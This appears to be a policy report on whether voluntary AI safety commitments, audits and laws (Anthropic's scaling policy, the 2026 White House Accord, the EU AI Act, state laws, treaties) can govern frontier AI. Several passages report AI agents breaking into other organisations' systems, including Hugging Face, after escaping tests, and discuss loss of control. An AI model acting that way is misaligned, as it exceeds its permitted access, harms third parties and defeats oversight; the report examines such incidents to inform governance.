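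The clauses also differ from retaliation that can deter rivals from cutting safeguards, because weakening OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't hurt a careless rival much and would mainly remove one of OpenAI's own disadvantages. But companies that include such clauses are being somewhat honest about their incentives, since under enough pressure they might drop an unconditional promise anyway.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement for models of that level. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the new version no longer required protection against employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model weights.

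A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training models even if its competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. Under the new version, the company would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

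Anthropic gave other reasons too. The tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the policy was a poor way to persuade others of the danger. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards planned for more advanced models, such as protecting weights from the best-equipped foreign spies, might be impossible for one company to provide. In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to having outsiders review some of the reports.

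These reasons are plausible, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the change damages the case for voluntary standards more than a broken promise at xAI would, because Anthropic invented this kind of policy and its leaders talk about catastrophe more than anyone else in the industry. If Anthropic couldn't keep a promise to pause once pausing looked expensive, other companies seem unlikely to keep one.

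Two months after dropping the promise in February, Anthropic still held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A company may therefore be more or less cautious than its written commitments suggest, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on them. Amodei wrote in November that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. After February, Anthropic's rivals and the public had to rely mainly on the company's willingness to do so.

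### The White House Accord

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration resisted most proposals that might slow the industry. By the summer of 2026, its approach had changed a little because of models that were good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see certain advanced models before release, according to Mondaq. The arrangement was confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of policy advocates in September, asked Trump to publish it. Publication matters for common standards because rivals and buyers can't hold a company to rules they haven't read.

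That summer's incidents, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, added to the pressure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

On September 29, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

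The document has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino describes its four layers, each of which checks the one before:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover hacking, biological weapons and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
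2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The design is sensible, and banks use something similar. The fourth layer could help with a common weakness of internal controls: the people who find a problem may not be able to make anyone listen. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Those concerns would have been harder to keep from a board committee that received the auditors' reports directly, if its members wanted to know about them.

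The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." This is the optimists' third claim, though the signatories gave no date. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

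The original text had no deadlines either. In October the government's AI task force adopted its charter, which Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, was first to report. On December 3 it met the six companies and announced dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
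|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

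These dates make the Accord easier to check than the promises of 2023. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask Meta for the name of its auditor. But a company can do most of what is in the table by hiring people and holding a meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write their own minimum standards, and the last item is only that each company "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

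The choice of auditor may matter more than the date. Suppose a company has a dangerous system, and each of five possible auditors independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If the company could sound out all five and hire the most lenient, the chance of a wrongful approval would rise to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, though she has an interest in the answer because her company sells such assessments.

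Even a perfect audit would not remove all of the danger. An auditor can check that a company follows its controls, but the Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop new models, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. The Accord also covers only six companies. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord, and no Chinese developer is taking part.

### A regulator that the industry runs

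In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that a standards body led by the United States test the most advanced models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, and wrote that testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. Musk suggested that developers test each other's models, and wanted three or four Chinese companies to take part.

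FINRA is self-regulation in the sense that it is a private organisation, paid for by brokers, that writes many of the rules they follow. But the law generally requires firms that sell shares to the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. The Accord has neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. Without its legal backing, FINRA would look a lot like the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

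The proposal's strength depends on which parts of FINRA the developers copy. A body that can only publish test results would help careful buyers. One that could stop a release would change the race between developers, because none would fall behind a rival by waiting for the result. The companies probably can't give it that power by themselves. A developer that disliked the body's decision could leave, and an agreement among competitors to block each other's products might break competition law.

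Inspectors from FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA said the fraud took place in another part of his business, which it had no authority to inspect. An AI standards body that tested models only shortly before release would have a similar gap in its oversight, since developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months first. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a company's own testing.

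Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She would add agreed ways of measuring safety, a channel for reporting failed tests to the people affected, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Otherwise, she fears, evaluation will become a box-ticking exercise. Developers could set up the reporting channel and the agreed measurements now, but a duty to fix problems needs someone who can enforce it.

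### Should companies write their own rules?

The best argument for self-regulation is speed. Companies can rewrite a policy in weeks, and they know more about their models than any legislator does. After the signing of the Accord, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals that a congressional task force on AI had made less than two years earlier. A law based on those proposals might now require tests for the wrong dangers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

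Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step". But he adds in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Huang went much further at the White House, saying "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." If he were right, the Accord would hardly be necessary, because companies would do everything in it for their own benefit. Amodei, who stood with him, said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion.

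Critics don't usually deny that companies know more or move faster. They doubt that companies will use these advantages for everyone else.

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler wants to ensure that AI developers make decisions in the public interest. He used to chair the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

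A company that regulates itself can strengthen its safety policy in a few weeks, but it can also weaken it just as quickly, as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4. Legislators would have needed a public debate and a vote to weaken a law.

Rohin Shah's preference for expert audits over public promises falls between the two camps. There is a good case for audits even if every company is sincere, because a company that makes a fixed promise has to guess which tests and safeguards will make sense for models that don't exist yet. If it guesses wrong, it must either do something pointless or break its word, and each broken promise makes the next one less believable. An expert auditor can examine the actual model and assess whether the company's reasons for thinking it safe are sound.

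Audits need experts whom the company can't easily replace, though, and whose objections have consequences. Steamboat inspectors achieved little while the owners paid them, and under the Accord each developer will hire its own auditor. Auditors also need a standard other than the company's own policy, because checking a company against that policy can show that it kept its promises but not that the promises were adequate. It may work better for a law or a standards body to set the goal and for experts to judge whether a particular developer has met it.

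Some companies now ask for more than self-regulation. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports a bill in Congress that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on practices the industry has already developed, but to decide for themselves what to require. This is close to the route from shared standards to law that the optimists predict. Such a law would also suit Microsoft, which helped develop those practices and can easily afford the tests.

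## Is binding regulation emerging, and could it become global?

Developers of the most advanced AI models already face binding rules in the European Union, California and China, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on January 1, 2027. The American state rules largely copy what leading developers were already doing voluntarily. The optimists' third claim has come true to the extent that binding regulation is emerging, but the other half of the claim, international agreement, has advanced much less. There have been a growing number of international meetings but only one treaty, which doesn't specifically address the gravest dangers.

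| Law | Main duties of a large frontier developer | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
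| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but report within 72 hours, and register | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (registration from 2027, framework and audits from 2028) | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general | As in New York |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

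### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026 and is mainly about transparency.

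The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its text, which a database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to:

- publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them;
- follow that framework;
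- summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- let the employees who handle these risks report dangers without punishment.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The definition also includes a model evading its developer's control, so an American statute now covers loss of control.

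SB 53 is the best evidence for the claim that law follows voluntary standards. Legislators wrote in the law that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough. The law therefore benefits the public most where a company had lagged behind. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report in 2025 broke only a voluntary commitment, but the same release would probably be illegal now.

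It also changes who interprets a safety policy. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI decided what its own ambiguous wording meant, but if California's attorney general sued over a similar case, a court would interpret the policy.

But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training, and the law doesn't forbid such a change. A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely.

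The penalties are also small. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The bad publicity from an attorney general's lawsuit would hurt it more than the fines, so the law depends partly on the same concern for reputation that the optimists count on.

### New York registers developers, and Illinois audits them

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's. It would have required developers to review their safety measures every year, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), with maximum penalties reduced to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE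 Act* finds that the final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law.

New York kept some provisions of its own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Large developers must also file a statement with their owners' names and contact details before they build or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a register rather than a licence, because nobody checks whether the model is safe before accepting the statement. However, the new office, which developers must fund, can write further rules, so New York could require more without passing another law.

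The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than any common practice among developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see the company's unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

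These conditions address only some of the objections to the auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord, because the developer still chooses the auditor and writes the framework that the auditor applies.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three state laws as close to a national standard. The laws also reach well beyond the United States because they apply to any developer with users in one of the three states, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world" (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

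### Europe wrote the law before the standards

The EU AI Act has a different origin. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT or any developer's frontier safety policy existed. Its basic design, with stricter rules for riskier uses, comes from European product safety law. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT made such models famous.

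The strictest of these duties apply to models that may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to show developers how to comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter borrows from the companies and looks much like one of their frontier safety policies. It lists loss of control among the risks developers must consider. The code also asks for things many companies had not offered, such as a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

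OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. Signing the code doesn't prove compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes that such codes have "limited legal effect".

That regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed a large part of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. Legislators explained that the technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities they needed. Europe had passed its law before the standards were ready, the reverse of the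 order that the optimists expect, and the missing standards then helped delay it.

The Omnibus was partly a retreat, but it also bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and those whose developers could foresee such images but lack reasonable safeguards against them. Investors had been unconcerned when Grok produced images undressing women earlier in the year, so in this case the law supplied an incentive that the market had not.

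### Big powers, small staff

Europe's penalties are far larger than California's. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission's *Article 101*). For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Fines for banned uses can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*).

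The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Officials may now evaluate a model themselves and restrict access to it, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. When a journalist asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would hurt a developer more than most fines, because it stops sales. It would do little about copies of a model that people had already downloaded, or about a model that the developer used only in its own laboratory in California.

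The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, or roughly one for each of those companies (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

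Because the Commission has few staff, it depends on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The same article, from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had set up the required point of contact by March. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its handling of the two companies will be the first serious test of the Act.

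### China controls what the public can use

China began regulating chatbots earlier than Europe or the American states. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must usually pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

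In one way this is stricter than anything in the West, because the government can stop a chatbot before anyone uses it. But the assessments concentrate on what the chatbot tells people, including about politics, and the measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. A model that was dangerous in the laboratory could therefore fall outside the rules. The rules grew out of the government's existing controls over the internet, not out of voluntary practice.

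On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

### Washington after the midterms

The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models, and the Trump administration has tried to restrain states that have passed their own. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states. The order doesn't override any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. That would take a court ruling or further government action.

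Congress could override state AI laws directly, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a larger bill, so there was then almost no support in the Senate for blocking state rules without replacing them. The vote did not test support for a federal law that would replace state rules with stronger ones.

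Such a law became more likely in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation was now much more likely. It also found that AI hadn't seemed to decide many votes outside some local contests, so few members of Congress owe their seats to the issue.

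The proposals vary widely in ambition. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, enough to matter even to a large company.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the list of traits would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds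 better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

Any of these bills needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The full ban has very little chance. The narrower ban has somewhat more, since Dario Amodei has proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself, but a limit is easier for a company to accept than a ban. The most likely route to a law seems to be a bargain in which the industry gets one national rulebook instead of several and the Democrats get rules with real penalties.

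### One treaty and many meetings

Governments have also created several international forums for AI, and almost none of them can oblige anyone to do anything.

| Agreement or body | Does it bind anyone? | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Only countries that ratify it | China, among many others |
| Summit declarations (2023–26) | No | The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris |
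| Network of national AI safety institutes | No | China |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No | Open to all UN members, but the United States voted against appointing the panel |
| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Every other nuclear power |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI risks, but points out that it doesn't specifically address the danger to humanity's survival. The treaty requires countries to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may exempt national security and have some choice about how to apply it to private companies. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing without ratifying doesn't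 oblige a country to carry out the treaty.

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The main result of the Seoul summit in 2024 was a set of promises by companies. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and his government refused to sign the declaration. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 leans on voluntary action by industry and contains less to disagree with, which made it easier for more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, to endorse it.

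The network of safety institutes is more practical. Its members are government bodies that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and they run joint exercises to check whether they get the same results. No treaty could work without this ability to test models. But the institutes can usually test a company's models only if the company agrees.

A United Nations panel of 40 scientists is to summarise the evidence on AI, roughly as the IPCC does for climate change, and governments are to discuss that evidence at an annual dialogue. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can inform governments through its reports, but it is not allowed to tell them what to do.

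American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible and easy to reach, because neither side wanted to give up that decision and neither had to accept verification.

### What would make an agreement work?

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need governments to share a view of the danger, a way to find out who is cheating, and a cost for those who do. The last two depend on each other. Suppose a country gains G by secretly breaking the agreement, the others catch it with probability q, and being caught costs it L. If it cares only about the average result, it will keep its word when:

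qL > G

If a country gains 10 by cheating and loses 30 if caught, other countries need to catch at least a third of cheats to deter it. If it loses only 12, they need to catch 83%. If it loses less than 10, even perfect inspection won't deter it. And if a country believes that secretly building the most powerful AI would put it permanently ahead of its rivals, the gain from cheating is huge, and other countries may have no punishment large enough to deter it.

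The Montreal Protocol of 1987 scores well on all three requirements. It phased out chemicals used in fridges and spray cans because they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Scientists had warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 they reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The treaty barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has stopped using almost all of the original chemicals.

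Compliance with the ban was fairly easy to check because scientists could measure the banned chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them were rising again. The next year, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The optimists could also point to business. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted controls, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It expected to sell substitutes, and a global rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with the old chemicals. AI companies have a similar reason to want rules that bind their rivals, but they lack a substitute. Nobody can yet offer a government safe superhuman AI in exchange for giving up the dangerous kind, although Yoshua Bengio hopes that his nonprofit will develop one.

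The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers a technology closer to AI, one that is useful in peacetime and decisive in war. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to nuclear power, and the five countries that already had the weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to bombs.

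The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is mixed but better than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers.

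The treaty succeeded mostly in stopping countries that didn't yet have the weapons from getting them, and it never made the countries that already had them give them up. An AI agreement that followed this pattern might stop dangerous systems from spreading widely. But it might not restrain the developers most likely to build such a system first, because they are in the countries that would be writing the rules.

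### Could inspectors find a secret training run?

Software leaves nothing in the air, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from very few factories. The data centres that hold them use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see them. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments keep track of who owns the advanced chips.
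2. Each chip occasionally saves a small record of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a full log of every large training run and shows that it followed the rules.
4. Inspectors pick some chips at random and check that their records match the logs.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a developer has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being used in that run, so inspectors who check 300 random chips have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that is.

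This only works for chips that inspectors know about. A country that smuggled chips or made them secretly would have an equivalent of Iraq's hidden programme. Better training methods are also reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, so the agreement would have to keep lowering its limits. Counting calculations shows how large a model is, but not whether it is safe. If the agreement were about the pace of research, inspectors would have to count the chips and also see what they were doing, which no government would happily show a rival.

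Like the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, governments could probably sustain a slowdown only if each noticed quickly when another sped up. An inspection that uncovered a secret three-month training run a year later would be of little use.

### Will large markets export their rules?

The most hopeful argument for global rules is that they could spread without a treaty. A company that sells worldwide often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make several versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because many of the rules that spread this way come from the EU.

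European rules should carry over to other countries quite well when they cover tests and safeguards during training, because a developer that spends $500 million training a model won't train a second, less careful one for other markets. They carry over less well when they cover anything a company can switch on or off by country, such as a label or a feature, and they don't constrain a company that can do without European customers. Meta has already withheld some models from Europe, citing uncertainty about its rules.

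Governments can also adopt each other's rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February, would let developers meet the state's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's. But it would also shield developers that publish their safety documents from liability for catastrophic harm they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. Rules that spread this way could therefore reduce developers' legal risk.

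Another hopeful argument is that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, so every government has a reason to prevent one. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments also already have a legal duty to act. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay where harm may be irreversible, and which they regard as a general principle of international law. Since human rights law obliges states to protect life, they conclude that states must regulate AI that might threaten human survival. They admit that the principle's exact scope is disputed. Even if they are right, no court could make the United States or China comply, so the argument is most useful to governments that already want to act.

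The American and Chinese governments seem to be moving closer in their views of the danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Two months earlier, Trump had signed an accord on "super intelligence". Uuk reports that officials in Brussels were hoping for a global deal after the American elections. But companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model could understand the danger and still race, and fear alone may not stop governments from racing either.

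### Do countries have to race?

Many people who doubt that global rules will come think neither the United States nor China will accept limits while the other might get ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute part of this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that countries have no strong reason to race each other into using AI unsafely. If a country let its hospitals and power stations adopt unreliable systems, its own people would suffer most of the accidents, and it would gain no lasting advantage over a rival that waited until the systems worked.

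This is convincing for ordinary uses. Countries don't compete to have the most dangerous roads, and most of them regulate cars without any treaty requiring it. The lack of a global agreement also matters less than it may seem for a chatbot that misleads airline passengers, because each country can deal with that by itself.

The argument is weaker for AI in war, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis, because a government may accept a higher risk of accidents to avoid losing. The argument is also about using AI, whereas Bengio and Amodei worry about the race to build it. Finally, it assumes that accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems from inside a test, and the harm from a more capable system that escaped its developer wouldn't be confined to one country.

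For that kind of danger, an agreement might not need many members at first. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the factories that make the best chips are in a handful of places. Far fewer governments would therefore have to agree than did on nuclear weapons or the ozone layer, but they include the American and Chinese governments, which think they have the most to gain from being ahead.

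## Can standards and laws arrive in time?

The optimists' fourth and last claim is that standards and laws will be in place before AI does irreversible harm. Laws tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars call the pacing problem. Older industries had time to learn from their accidents, but a law passed even a month after an irreversible AI accident would come too late.

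Governments can't solve this simply by acting earlier, because people rarely know what harm a technology will do while they can still easily change it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *WHAT IS YOUR FAVORITE DEEP, ELEGANT, OR BEAUTIFUL EXPLANATION?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

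Europe ran into the first half of the dilemma with its AI Act, which legislators had to extend after ChatGPT appeared. The second half is starting to apply too. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that investment in AI could make up as much as 2.5% of the American economy in 2027. A rule that made AI much less profitable would therefore hurt many people outside the industry, who would have good reason to oppose the rule.

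### How long laws take

The table counts from the first official proposal until the law came into force.

| Law | First proposal | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983, when Nordic governments proposed controls on CFCs | January 1989 | More than 5 years |
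| First US steamboat safety law | 1824, in a bill in the House | 1838 | 14 years |

These figures make governments look faster than they were. The Commission couldn't fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026, two years after the AI Act came into force. Scientists had warned about the ozone layer nine years before the Nordic proposal, and the steamboat law that seems to have worked was the second, passed in 1852.

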